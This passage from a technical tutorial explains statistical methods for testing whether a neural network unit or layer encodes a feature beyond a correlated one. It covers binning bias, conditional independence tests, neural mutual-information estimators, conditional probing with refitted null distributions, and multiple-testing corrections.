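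### Coarse bins

Binning a continuous A discards information about it even if the measurement is perfect. Suppose A has a standard normal distribution, and R and B each have a correlation of 0.9 with A but are otherwise independent:

R = 0.9A + √0.19 e₁ and B = 0.9A + √0.19 e₂

where e₁ and e₂ are independent standard normal noise. The true CMI is zero. If A has variance v within a bin, R and B have a covariance of 0.81v there, and each has a variance of 0.81v + 0.19. Their correlation within the bin is therefore

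0.81v / (0.81v + 0.19)

Splitting A at its median leaves v = 1 − 2/π = 0.363 in each half, so the correlation is 0.294/0.484 = 0.61. For more than two bins, the table gives the pooled within-bin correlation, calculated from the average of v over equally filled bins.

| Bins for A | Average variance of A within a bin | Remaining correlation of R and B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no conditioning) | 1 | 0.81 |
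| 2 | 0.363 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.139 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.055 | 0.19 |

A correlation of 0.19 is significant at p = 0.05 with about 110 inputs. Most of this correlation comes from the two outermost of the eight bins, which cover the long tails of the distribution. The correlation is 0.44 in those two and between 0.03 and 0.07 in the other six, so splitting the outer bins further would help more than splitting all eight.

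Measurement error can distort the result more than binning does. If the recorded A has a correlation of 0.95 with the true A, the partial correlation of R and B given the recorded A is 0.29, compared with 0.19 when A is measured perfectly but split into eight bins.

The same problem occurs with other numbers. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* that if three jointly Gaussian variables all depend on each other, and two are independent given the third, then those two are always dependent given a binned version of the third.

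More data therefore requires narrower bins, as Kim, Neykov and colleagues point out in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021). In a narrow bin of width h, the variance of A is about h²/12, so the remaining correlation shrinks in proportion to h². Chance correlations shrink in proportion to 1/√N. To keep the remaining correlation below the level of chance, h has to shrink faster than N^(−1/4), so a hundred times more data requires bins less than a third as wide. Kim and colleagues proved that this rate is enough if the distributions of R and B change smoothly enough with A. Narrow bins contain few inputs, which reduces power. To recover some of the power, they shuffle within fine bins but calculate the test statistic with coarser ones.

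Sometimes the researcher receives A already binned. A star rating, for example, is a coarse version of how much a reviewer liked a film. Sun and colleagues' 2024 test estimates the relationships between the underlying continuous variables. It splits each variable into high and low values, counts how often two variables are high together, and finds the correlation that would produce this count if the underlying variables were Gaussian. It then computes partial correlations from these estimates. The test assumes that the variables are Gaussian, at least after an increasing transformation. Splitting every variable in two also wastes data, and *A Sample-Efficient Conditional Independence Test in the Presence of Discretization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that avoids this.

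These problems may also affect the macaque recordings. Ince and colleagues sorted each visual feature into eight bins, and their formula for contrast may not match exactly what a cell responds to. If all three features are imperfect measures of one visual property, a site that tracks only that property could pass every pairwise test. Imperfect measurement would normally make the CMI smaller than the ordinary information, as in the label example, but Ince and colleagues found it larger. Imperfect measurement is therefore unlikely to explain their whole result, although the repeated showings may also have inflated the CMI.

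### The theorem of Shah and Peters

When A is continuous, no two inputs have exactly the same value, so every test has to compare inputs whose values are only close. Shah and Peters (2019) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that this is a fundamental obstacle. If a test of whether R and B are independent given A has a false positive rate of at most 5% for *every* distribution in which they are, then it has at most a 5% chance of detecting *any* dependence, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting the null hypothesis at random 5% of the time. This is true at every sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

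The proof starts with any distribution in which R depends on B at fixed A. It rounds A to a large number of binary digits and writes the digits of B after them. The altered A is almost identical to the original, but its exact value determines B up to rounding, so R is independent of the rounded B given the altered A. After some further steps to make all the variables continuous, the resulting distribution satisfies the null hypothesis, but the test can't distinguish its data from the original data. If the test rejects often for the original distribution, it will also reject often for this one.

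*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which R and B each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of A plus independent noise. R and B are independent given A, but to anyone who doesn't know which digit matters, they look strongly related and A looks irrelevant.

Real units are unlikely to respond to the thirtieth decimal digit of a variable, and He and colleagues doubt that such constructions explain why conditional tests so often fail in practice. But less extreme functions can cause the same problem. Shah and Peters simulated data in which R and B both equal a wavy function of A plus independent noise. At 100, 1,000 and 10,000 samples, fast enough waves always pushed the false positive rate of their own test above 5%.

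The theorem doesn't apply if A has only a few values. With a yes/no A, the researcher can test independence in each stratum and combine the results, as the within-stratum shuffle does. According to Kim and colleagues, the key question is whether values of A recur. Word identity is discrete, for instance, but most words in a small sample may occur only once, and such words contribute nothing to a within-stratum shuffle.

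Researchers can still test with a continuous A if they rule out some distributions in advance, for example by assuming that R and B change smoothly with A, or if they know the distribution of B given A. They then have to justify that assumption.

### Tests for a continuous feature

*Local permutation* extends the within-stratum shuffle by exchanging B values between inputs with similar values of A. In the version that Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, studied, the researcher can choose the bins after looking at A, but not at R or B. The bins can be as small as two inputs:

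1. Sort the inputs by A and pair each with its neighbour.
2. Count the pairs in which the input with the higher R also has the higher B.
3. Compare the count with what fair coin flips would give, since under the null hypothesis either order is about equally likely.

For pairs, Chen, Hore and Barber proved that the false positive rate exceeds the chosen level by at most

4 Σ d_R d_B

where the sum covers all pairs. Here d_R measures how much the distribution of R differs between the two values of A in a pair, as the largest difference in the probability of any event, and d_B does the same for B. Because the two are multiplied, it is enough for either R or B to change slowly with A. Chen, Hore and Barber also show that using pairs instead of larger bins costs at most a constant loss of power if the relationships are smooth. Simple counting does miss effects that change sign, such as the mixed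 unit's, and the researcher would need a different statistic for those.

*Nearest-neighbour CMI tests* combine local permutation with the nearest-neighbour estimator of CMI. *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information* (Runge, 2017) describes a version that gives each input the value of one of its k nearest neighbours in A, avoiding repeats where possible. In simulations with 1,000 samples, a k of about 5 to 10 kept the false positive rate near the chosen level. A larger k produced too many false positives because the shuffling mixed inputs with different values of A. With a k of 3 or less, the shuffled data stayed too similar to the original, which reduced power.

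The estimator has its own neighbour count, which Runge recommends setting to 10–20% of the sample, far more than the three or so that suit an accurate estimate. Using more neighbours increases the bias but reduces the random variation, and the variation matters more for a test. The method is slow because it repeats the neighbour search for every shuffle. It also assumes that the distributions of R and B hardly change across a neighbourhood.

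The *conditional randomisation test*, which Candès and colleagues introduced in 2018, draws new values of B from its distribution given A. Experimenters sometimes know this distribution, as with Harris and Miller's redrawn stimuli, but otherwise they have to estimate it. Estimating it may be easier for language models than for brains, because it requires only labelled text, not the network's activations.

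Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, reorder the existing values of B instead of drawing new ones. Under the estimated distribution, some orders fit the A values better than others, and the test chooses these with higher probability. If that distribution is wrong, both this test and the conditional randomisation test can give too many false positives. Berrett and colleagues proved that, for the worst choice of test statistic, the increase is no larger for their test.

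The *generalised covariance measure*, or GCM, replaces shuffling with regression. Shah and Peters predict R from A and B from A, using any regression method, and keep the residuals r and b. The test statistic is

T = √N × mean(rb) / sd(rb)

where sd is the standard deviation. If R and B are independent given A and the regressions are good enough, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so an absolute value above 1.96 gives p < 0.05.

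Each residual is the sum of real noise and the regression's error. Under the null hypothesis, products that involve real noise average out, but the product of the two regression errors may not. For the regressions to be good enough, the main requirement is that the product of their mean squared errors is much smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of inputs. With 10,000 inputs and noise of variance 1, a mean squared error well below 0.01 in each regression would be enough. This is a modest requirement for a smooth function of one variable, and the researcher can partly check it by comparing the regressions' predictions with new data.

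If both regressions miss the same curve in the relationship with A, their errors rise and fall together and T becomes too large. This happened in the exclamation-mark example, where R and B both depended on the absolute value of A. A linear regression would miss that dependence entirely, while a flexible one would remove it. Such regression errors are the main cause of false positives, according to He and colleagues, both for GCM and for *kernel tests*, which compare many nonlinear functions of the variables at once.

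GCM detects only an average covariance, so, like partial correlation, it would miss the mixed unit, whose opposite responses in the two strata cancel. It would also miss the XOR unit. He and colleagues discuss a weighted version, which multiplies each product of residuals by a weight that depends on A. With weights of +1 for negative reviews and −1 for the rest, it would detect both units.

| Test | Main assumption | Main weakness |
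|---|---|---|
| Local permutation | R or B changes little with A within a bin | Needs narrower bins as N grows |
| Nearest-neighbour CMI | R and B change little with A within a neighbourhood | Slow with large samples |
| Conditional randomisation or permutation | The distribution of B given A is known or well estimated | Errors in that distribution can cause false positives |
| GCM | Regressions predict R and B from A accurately | Misses effects that average to zero |

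All of these tests take the recorded A as exact. None of them would help with the annotator's mistakes.

### When A and B hardly ever differ

The opposite failure occurs when A and B are so closely related that the data contain almost no information about B at fixed A. If sentiment and negation agree in 99.9% of 1,000 reviews, they differ in one, perhaps a negative review without a negation word. Each within-stratum shuffle moves the label "no negation word" to a random negative review. If the unit is on in 82% of negative reviews, the label has an 18% chance of landing on one where the unit is off. The p-value therefore can't be lower than about 0.18, even if the unit is off for the real exception. The test could not have detected the negation unit or any other unit with the same overall rate, so a non-significant result is no evidence that the unit doesn't encode negation.

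A researcher can check for this before looking at the unit's activations:

- Count the inputs for each combination of A and B. For a continuous A, predict B from A and see how much variance remains.
- Calculate H(B|A), the ceiling on the CMI, which falls to 0.011 bits at 99.9% agreement.
- Simulate a unit with the weakest response to B that would be of interest, using the real values of A and B, and count how often the test detects it.

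The third check is the most informative because it gives the power directly. If the power is low, the best remedy is to collect or write more inputs in which A and B differ. Choosing inputs by their values of A and B doesn't bias the test, because if the unit's response depends only on A, it does so whatever the mix of inputs. The size of the CMI does depend on the mix.

Label errors matter more when exceptions are rare. If sentiment and negation truly agree in 99% of reviews and the annotator mislabels 1%, then half of the apparent exceptions are mislabelled reviews. Among reviews labelled negative, the sentiment unit would be on in 90% of those with a negation word and only 50% of those without, so it would seem to respond strongly to negation. A set of 1,000 reviews would contain about 20 apparent exceptions, few enough for the researcher to read them all.

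### Features that nobody measured

Even if A is measured perfectly, controlling for it may not be enough. Long reviews contain more words of every kind, so at fixed sentiment they are more likely to include a negation word. A unit that responds to length will therefore have a positive CMI with negation given sentiment. It encodes negation beyond sentiment by the definition used here, even though it doesn't respond to negation words.

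Researchers who infer causes from data face the same problem. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) lists *causal sufficiency*, the assumption that every common cause of the measured variables is also measured, among the field's standard assumptions. If a common cause is missing, an algorithm that makes this assumption may wrongly draw a direct link between two of that cause's effects. Other algorithms allow for hidden causes and mark such links as ambiguous. Similarly, a positive CMI means that the unit responds to B or to something else that varies with B when A is fixed.

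Adding length to the conditioning variables solves this case, but some variables should not be added. Averin and colleagues explain that conditioning on a common *effect* of two independent variables makes them dependent. Suppose a unit's activity is unrelated to negation words, but both influence the rating the model predicts for a review. Among reviews with the same predicted rating, the unit's activity and negation words will usually be related. The conditioning variables should therefore describe the input, not the model's output or anything else computed after the unit.

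Recordings of the unit, A and B alone may not be enough to tell whether A is badly measured or the unit and B share an additional feature. Fomins and colleagues describe two situations that can produce identical data. In the first, the unit and B are both exact copies of a hidden variable T, while the recorded A mixes T with unrelated activity. In the second, A is an exact copy of T, while the unit and B both mix T with a second hidden variable. The unit's CMI with B is positive in both situations, but in the first this is due only to the poor measurement of A, whereas in the second the unit and B share the second hidden variable, which A lacks.

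A second, independent measurement of T would tell them apart, because it can add information about the unit only if the first measurement is inexact. In the film example, the second annotator's labels would add 0.091 bits of information about the sentiment unit beyond the first annotator's labels, exactly as much as the negation words appear to add.

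## Many correlated features and high-dimensional activations

If a researcher conditions on a review's sentiment, length, genre and other properties all at once, the strata soon become too small to test. Data also runs short when the candidate variable is an embedding (a list of perhaps hundreds of numbers that represents the meaning of a word or sentence), or when the researcher tests a whole layer instead of one unit.

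### How fast the strata multiply

If A consists of k yes/no features, there are 2^k strata. With four activation bins and a yes/no B, each stratum adds 3 degrees of freedom, for a total of 3 × 2^k. The table gives the first-order bias for 25,000 inputs and the number of inputs that would put four in each cell. In simulations, Ince and colleagues needed four inputs per cell to detect an effect reliably.

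| Yes/no features (k) | Strata | Degrees of freedom | Bias at N = 25,000 (bits) | Inputs for four per cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 0.0002 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 96 | 0.003 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3,072 | 0.089 | 32,768 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 98,304 | 2.8 | 1,048,576 |

With ten features, the bias is almost three quarters of the negation unit's true CMI of 0.122 bits. With 15 features, there are more strata than inputs, and the formula gives a bias above 1 bit, which is impossible because a yes/no B has at most 1 bit of entropy.

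The shuffle also stops working. If the 15 features are independent and each is present half the time, about 47% of the inputs are alone in their stratum, so shuffling can't change their B values. Another 36% are in strata of two. Swapping the two B values in such a stratum doesn't change the plug-in CMI, because the stratum's information is 1 bit in either order if the two inputs differ in both activation bin and B, and zero otherwise. That leaves fewer than a fifth of the inputs for which shuffling can change the CMI. With 20 features, only two or three strata would contain more than two inputs. Nearly every shuffle would then give the same CMI as the real data, and the test couldn't detect anything.

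With this many features, a researcher has to model the relationships instead of counting examples for each combination of feature values. The generalised covariance measure does this with two regressions, which can take hundreds of features as inputs.

For a yes/no B, the researcher can also keep the strata by training a classifier to predict B from all the features, then conditioning on a single number, the predicted probability that B is present. Suppose 300 reviews differ in length, genre and sentiment, but each has a 70% chance of containing a negation word. Within this group, the features don't help predict B any further, so a unit that responds only to those features must be independent of B. This holds only when conditioning on the true probability. If the classifier is wrong, or its predictions are grouped into coarse bins, incomplete conditioning produces false positives again.

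### Estimators that train a neural network

Binning is impractical for a layer or an embedding, because even ten binary units have 1,024 joint states. Nearest-neighbour methods can handle slightly more dimensions. Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, tested the standard nearest-neighbour estimator on pairs of variables that shared 1 bit of information through one dimension and had only noise in the others. With 13 or more dimensions, 10,000 samples were not enough to bring the estimate within 0.1 bits of the true value.

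Neural estimators avoid describing the full distribution. They train a network called a *critic*, which receives a pair (r, b) and gives it a score T(r, b). Some pairs come from the same input, while others combine R from one input with B from another. If R and B are independent, real and mismatched pairs look alike. Otherwise, the critic can learn to give real pairs higher scores. The *Donsker–Varadhan bound* converts the scores into bits:

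I(R;B) ≥ mean of T over real pairs − log₂( mean of 2^T over mismatched pairs )

This inequality holds for any critic when the means are taken over the whole population, and the best possible critic makes the two sides equal. MINE, a 2018 estimator, trains the critic to maximize the right-hand side.

*InfoNCE*, also from 2018, is a contrastive method. For each r in a batch of K pairs, the critic has to pick out the real partner from the K candidates. The bound is

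I(R;B) ≥ log₂ K + mean of log₂ [ 2^T(rᵢ,bᵢ) / Σⱼ 2^T(rᵢ,bⱼ) ]

The fraction can't exceed 1, so the estimate can't exceed log₂ K. In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) ran simulations with batches of K = 128 and found that InfoNCE estimates leveled off near 7 bits, whatever the true value was. Below that ceiling, the estimates varied less than those from the other estimators.

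With limited data, the critic eventually memorises which pairs are real. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that the estimate on the training data then keeps rising past the true value, while the estimate on held-out data peaks and collapses. The training estimate therefore can't be used to decide when to stop, so they stop at the held-out peak and report the training estimate from that point. This may estimate the true value well, but it comes from data the critic has already seen, so a significance test needs shuffled datasets put through the same procedure.

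### The limit on large information values

A better critic can't solve the whole problem. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that takes N samples and returns a number which, with 99% confidence, is no larger than the true mutual information. If this guarantee holds for every possible distribution, then for N of at least 50 the number will, with at least 96% probability, be no larger than

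(2 ln N + 5) / ln 2 bits

which is about 27 bits for N = 1,000. The true information could be hundreds of bits.

The reason is easiest to see in the Donsker–Varadhan bound. Its second term averages 2^T over mismatched pairs, and a few extremely rare pairs with huge scores T can dominate that average. If we alter the distribution of mismatched pairs so that one in N is a real pair, a sample of N has at least a 25% chance of containing none of these, and it then looks just like a sample from the original distribution. But the alteration limits the divergence between real and mismatched pairs to log₂ N bits, or about 10 bits for N = 1,000. A guarantee that covers every distribution has to allow for this possibility. McAllester and Stratos use a related argument about rare values to get the limit for mutual information.

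For one unit and a yes/no B, the limit makes no difference, since the CMI is at most 1 bit. A layer and an embedding, however, may share tens of bits, and the usual way of calculating CMI from such estimates is to subtract one from another:

I(R;B|A) = I(R;A,B) − I(R;A)

Even if both estimates are valid lower bounds, their difference is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the CMI. Suppose a layer depends only on A, and both true values are 6 bits. If the critic given A and B estimates 5.5 bits and the critic given only A estimates 5, the difference is 0.5 bits, although the true CMI is 0. This could easily happen if B expresses part of A in a form that is easier for the critic to use. The difference can also be too small. If the true values are 12 and 9 bits, InfoNCE with batches of 128 can give about 7 for both, making the difference about 0 instead of 3 bits.

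*HiMaCon* (2025), a paper on how robots can learn concepts for handling objects, calculates CMI this way, adding two MINE estimates and subtracting two others. This may do little harm in a training objective, but it would be a poor basis for a claim about what a network encodes.

It is safer to bound the CMI directly by training one critic to distinguish real triples (r, a, b) from triples in which b is a fresh draw given a. Those draws are hard to get when A has many dimensions. *C-MI-GAN* (2020) uses adversarial training, in which one network generates values and a critic is trained to distinguish them from real ones. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) uses a conditional version of InfoNCE after mapping the variables to fewer dimensions, a step it describes as routine.

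### Learning a smaller representation first

Reducing the dimensions often works, because two variables with a thousand dimensions each may be related through only a few. Gowri and colleagues train a neural network to compress each variable to eight numbers. They require each set of eight numbers to predict the *other* variable as well as preserve its own, because a network trained only to preserve its own variable could discard a faint feature that is the only link between the two. They train the networks on half of the data and apply a nearest-neighbour estimator to the compressed values of the other half, so that overfitting can't create a relationship.

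In the test where nearest neighbours failed at 13 dimensions, this method needed at most 4,000 samples for up to 50 dimensions, the most tested. With 2,000 samples, its estimates remained stable at 5,000 dimensions if the variables shared only a few dimensions, but it lost its advantage when every dimension was part of the relationship.

Gowri and colleagues also applied it to embeddings from a protein language model, with 1,024 dimensions per protein. They estimated 2.8 bits of information between ligands and the receptors they bind to, but less than 0.05 bits on average when they shuffled the pairs 20 times. MINE gave estimates near zero, so it would have missed the relationship.

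Abdelaleem and colleagues also found that the number of samples needed depends on the number of hidden variables. They used random neural networks to expand ten hidden variables, carrying 4 bits of information, into 500 dimensions on each side. About 256 samples were enough for an accurate estimate. With 100 hidden variables and the same 4 bits, 100,000 samples recovered only part of the information. In their analysis of a simpler linear model, the number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of hidden dimensions and falls as the information rises. Measuring a weak dependence on B therefore takes far more data than these 4-bit examples suggest.

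One recommended check is to repeat the mutual information estimate on halves, thirds and smaller fractions of the data, down to tenths, and plot the estimates against the number of parts the data was split into. If the points lie on a straight line, the researcher extends the line to estimate the value for unlimited data. If they curve, the researcher should report that the estimation failed. On pairs of noisy handwritten digits that shared only their label, this method gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits from 16,384 samples, against a true value of about 3.3 bits.

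*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared nearest-neighbour methods, critics and newer estimators based on diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. No class of methods was best in every setting. Nearest-neighbour methods were best in low dimensions and needed the least computation. Critics worked with as few as 500 samples when the true information was small, but failed when it was large. Diffusion models did best with many dimensions and a lot of information. In one test with 64 dimensions and 100,000 samples, they recovered about 144 of 185 bits. This estimate can be far above McAllester and Stratos' limit because it isn't a guaranteed lower bound.

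Compressing the data mattered more than the choice of method. Foresti and colleagues paired photographs from the same class, so that the pairs shared up to 3.3 bits of information. The critics failed completely on raw pixels. After an image classifier had reduced each photograph to 16 numbers, the critics were accurate to about 0.04 bits, and one of the two nearest-neighbour methods was accurate to about 0.01 bits. With 512 numbers per photograph, the critics were accurate to 0.07 bits, but the nearest-neighbour methods took too long to run. When the pairs were unrelated, the better of the two diffusion estimators was off by 0.1 bits, which is too large an error for testing whether the shared information is zero.

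All these benchmarks measure ordinary mutual information. For CMI, it matters which variable the researcher compresses. Compressing R or B on its own can lose real information but can't create any, since

I(f(R);g(B)|A) ≤ I(R;B|A)

for any functions f and g. Compressing A, however, can create false positives, just as coarse bins do. So the routine of mapping every variable to fewer dimensions is safe for a test of CMI only if the small version of A keeps everything that links R to B.

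### Gaussian estimates in many dimensions

If the variables are jointly Gaussian, their covariances determine every information value. The bias then grows with the product of the dimensions instead of exponentially. To first order, it is

bias of I(R;B|A) ≈ d_R d_B / (2N ln 2)

where d_R and d_B are the numbers of dimensions of R and B. The dimensions of A matter only if they are a sizeable fraction of N. With 25,000 inputs, the bias for one unit and a 300-dimensional embedding is 0.009 bits. For a layer of 768 units and the same embedding, it is almost 7 bits, so a whole layer still needs correction or compression.

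*Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) extended the BROJA decomposition to this setting. For a single Gaussian unit, BROJA assigns no unique information to the less informative feature. But both features can have unique information about a layer, for example if one unit responds to A and another responds to B. In an example of this kind with a known answer, their method was correct to within 10⁻⁷ bits, while the minimum mutual information definition was wrong by more than 0.1 bits.

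Their method handled variables with 1,024 dimensions each, but only when they supplied the exact covariances. They tested estimation from samples with ten dimensions per variable and 100 to 1,000 samples, where the uncorrected values were often far too high. To correct them, they start from a known formula for the bias of the joint information I(R;A,B), which depends only on the dimensions and the sample size. They then assume that the union information, which is everything except synergy, is too high by the same percentage:

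corrected union = estimated union × ( 1 − bias of I(R;A,B) / estimated I(R;A,B) )

Venkatesh and colleagues found that the corrected values came close to the true ones in their tests, but they call the method heuristic and don't prove that it works in general.

For recordings from mouse visual cortex, they kept only 20 *principal components* per brain area, which are the directions in which activity varies most. By the rule of thumb from Lorenz and colleagues, 20 dimensions require more than 240 samples. But the direction that responds to B may have little variance, so a negative result from principal components is weak evidence. Like any method based on covariances, this method can also mistake a nonlinear response to A for a response to B.

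### Comparing predictions

A whole layer usually has a different pattern of activations for every input, so the pattern identifies the input. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out from it whether the review contains a negation word. The true CMI between any such layer and negation, given sentiment, is therefore 0.469 bits, the highest possible value, even if the network is untrained, so better estimation wouldn't help CMI distinguish two such layers. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an encrypted document, which has as much mutual information with its topic as the readable version does.

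A more useful question is how much of the information a simple predictor can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined *usable information* to measure this. The researcher chooses a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. The remaining uncertainty about B is the average loss of the best predictor in the family:

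H_V(B|R) = min over f in V of the mean of −log₂ f(b|r)

where f(b|r) is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct answer. If V contains every possible function, this is the ordinary conditional entropy.

Hewitt and colleagues extended the definition to information beyond a baseline:

I_V(R→B|A) = H_V(B|A) − H_V(B|A,R)

The researcher can estimate how much R improves the prediction of B beyond A by training one probe on A alone and another on A and R together, then comparing their losses on held-out data. Adding R lowers the loss by 0.122 bits, from 0.469 to 0.347, if R is the negation unit, but leaves it at 0.469 if R is the sentiment unit.

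Before this, researchers often trained one probe on R alone and another on A alone, then subtracted A's score from R's. This gives 0.320 − 0.531 = −0.211 bits for the negation unit, and the result for the sentiment unit is the same. The comparison penalises a unit for lacking information that A already provides, so it can't show whether the unit adds information beyond A.

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing on two language models, ELMo and RoBERTa, with word embeddings as A. The older comparison had suggested that part-of-speech information fades in RoBERTa's later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word embeddings fades, while the information that comes from context lasts much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods led to the same conclusions.

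#### How the family of probes affects the answer

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes. Like a linear regression, a linear probe that already has sentiment as an input gains nothing from the mixed unit or the XOR unit. Adding the product of A and R as another input would recover all the information in both cases.

A weak probe can also produce a gain when the true CMI is zero. In the exclamation-mark example, a linear probe can't calculate strength of feeling from sentiment (A), so it predicts the number of exclamation marks (B) badly. Adding R, which depends only on that strength, greatly improves the prediction, even though R contains no information about B beyond what is in A.

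Both errors follow from a result by Zhu and Rudzicz, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) summarises. A probe's loss equals the true remaining uncertainty plus the probe's own error in approximating the correct probabilities. The gain from adding R is therefore

gain = I(R;B|A) + error of the probe given A − error of the probe given A and R

If A has only a few values, the baseline probe can learn the right probability for each one, so its error is close to zero and the gain can only understate the CMI. If A is an embedding or a long list of features, that error may be large, and the gain may come from a poor baseline probe. Researchers therefore need to tune the baseline probe at least as carefully as the other probe.

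The choice of A matters just as much. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes probes that predict from a language model's activations whether the model will avoid a given ingredient. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 65% for always giving the most common answer. But a baseline that uses only how often the model avoids each ingredient was right 77.4% of the time, which reduces the probe's apparent advantage from 18.8 percentage points to 6.4.

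#### Floors and ceilings

The gain from conditional probing also has a maximum, and *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes reporting it. The *floor* is how well a simple description of the input predicts B, the *ceiling* is how well the full input predicts it, and the maximum gain, or *headroom*, is the gap between them. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, then tested them on studies with much noisier measurements. The network still captured about 95% of the headroom, although the drop in gain from 0.58 to 0.31 (as a share of variance explained) would look like a failure on its own. The headroom had fallen from 0.62 to 0.33.

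Garg then calculated floors for well-known probing results. Earlier researchers had found that probes can read the coordinates of places from the activations of Llama-2, a language model. Short sequences of letters from the place names already explain 61% of the variance in coordinates worldwide, but the published probes explain much more. For locations within New York City, the letter sequences explain 33% and the probes explain 22–36%, so those probes don't provide evidence that the model has a map of the city.

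Another case is a network trained on the moves of the board game Othello, in which discs change colour during play. A linear probe for the colour of each square was right 74% of the time. A baseline that uses who placed each disc but ignores the colour changes reaches 80%. Garg concludes that disc placement accounts for the probe's accuracy. However, the activations might still add information beyond disc placement, because this comparison only subtracts the accuracies of two separate probes, as researchers did before conditional probing. A single probe given both the activations and disc placement might do better than 80%.

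#### Predicting the activations instead

With many features, it can be easier to predict R from the features than to predict the features from R. Shen and colleagues call this an *encoding probe*. They used linear regression to predict a layer's activations from all their features at once, then removed one group at a time and measured how much worse the prediction became. In BERT, a language model from 2018, removing grammatical features made the prediction worse even when the regression still had an embedding of each word. Shen and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes grammar beyond what the words alone explain.

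The result depends on how well the embeddings represent the words. If BERT's response to a word isn't a linear function of the word's embedding, a label such as "noun" may improve the prediction only because it helps identify the word. A regression that can learn a separate response to each common word would be a stricter test. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that linear regression may miss nonlinear relationships.

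### A null distribution from refitted probes

Even on held-out data, chance can produce a small gain, so conditional probing needs a null distribution too. The probes have to go through training again for each shuffle:

1. Split the documents into a training set and a test set.
2. Train one probe on A and another on A and R, and record the gain on the test set.
3. Shuffle B within strata of A. If A has too many features for strata, draw new labels for B from a classifier's predicted probabilities given A.
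4. Train both probes again from scratch on the new labels, with the same settings, and record the gain.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, and calculate the p-value as for CMI.

This also protects against the weak-probe error in the exclamation-mark example. The new labels still depend on strength of feeling, so R helps the linear probe predict them as much as it helps with the real labels. The gain is then no larger than expected under the null distribution, and the test correctly finds nothing beyond A. With labels from a classifier, this works only if the classifier can learn how B depends on strength. Scoring the original probes on shuffled labels would miss the effect, because those probes were not trained on the new labels.

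*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) illustrates the difference between a null of no relationship and a null of nothing beyond A. It describes a probe that uses the activations of a 70-billion-parameter language model to predict which of two kinds of response the model will give. At the best layer, the probe's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds, was 87%, and it beat all 200 refits on shuffled labels, so p ≈ 1/201. But the same probe reached 72% on the activations of a much smaller model, which had never produced those responses. Some prompts are more ambiguous than others, and this shows in the activations of both models. The shuffles ruled out chance as an explanation for the probe's accuracy, but not the ambiguity of the prompts. The smaller model is a better control for ambiguity, although the paper notes that the larger model may also represent the same ambiguity in more detail.

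### Choosing a method

The table applies when inputs are independent and A is recorded accurately. The sample sizes for learned representations come from tests of ordinary mutual information between strongly related variables, so a weak CMI will need more samples.

| Case | Method | Main assumption | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has a few yes/no features; one unit | Within-stratum shuffle of CMI | The strata capture A fully | About 32 × 2^k for four activation bins and a yes/no B |
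| A has many features; one unit | Generalised covariance measure, or strata of the predicted probability of B | Models predict accurately from A | Enough to make the models' errors small, which depends on how complex the relationships are |
| B is an embedding | Compress B, then use nearest neighbours or a critic that targets CMI directly | R and B are related through a few dimensions, and A keeps everything that links them | From a few hundred to several thousand in published tests |
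| R is a layer, and relationships are roughly linear | Gaussian CMI or decomposition, with bias correction | The data are close to Gaussian | More than 12 per dimension, after any compression |
| R is a layer, and B has labels | Conditional probing with refitted probes | The chosen probes can use A fully and can read B from the layer | Enough that more training data no longer lowers the held-out loss of either probe |

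## Screening many units against many variables

Researchers often don't know in advance what a unit might respond to, so they test every unit against every variable they have. With 10,000 units and 50 variables, that takes 500,000 tests. Even if no unit is related to any variable, about 25,000 of these tests will give p < 0.05 and 500 will give p < 0.001.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates the problem on an untrained BERT model with random weights. It reports correlations between the sentiment of 300 IMDb sentences and the main directions of variation in each layer's activations. Some correlations reached p < 0.05, although they probably wouldn't remain significant after a correction for the number of tests. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without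 such a correction found brain regions that seemed to respond.

The number of conditional tests grows even faster, because each test pairs a candidate variable with a correlated feature. Fifty variables form 2,450 ordered pairs, so screening 10,000 units takes 24.5 million tests.

### Corrections and the number of shuffles

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. For 500,000 tests, the threshold becomes 10⁻⁷, and measuring a p-value that small would take about 10 million shuffles per pair.

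The *Benjamini–Hochberg correction* is less strict. It aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the accepted pairs below a chosen level, such as 5%. The researcher sorts the m p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k. If it accepts 5,000 of the 500,000 pairs, the threshold is 0.0005, and reaching a p-value that low takes only about 2,000 shuffles per pair. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of dependence between them.

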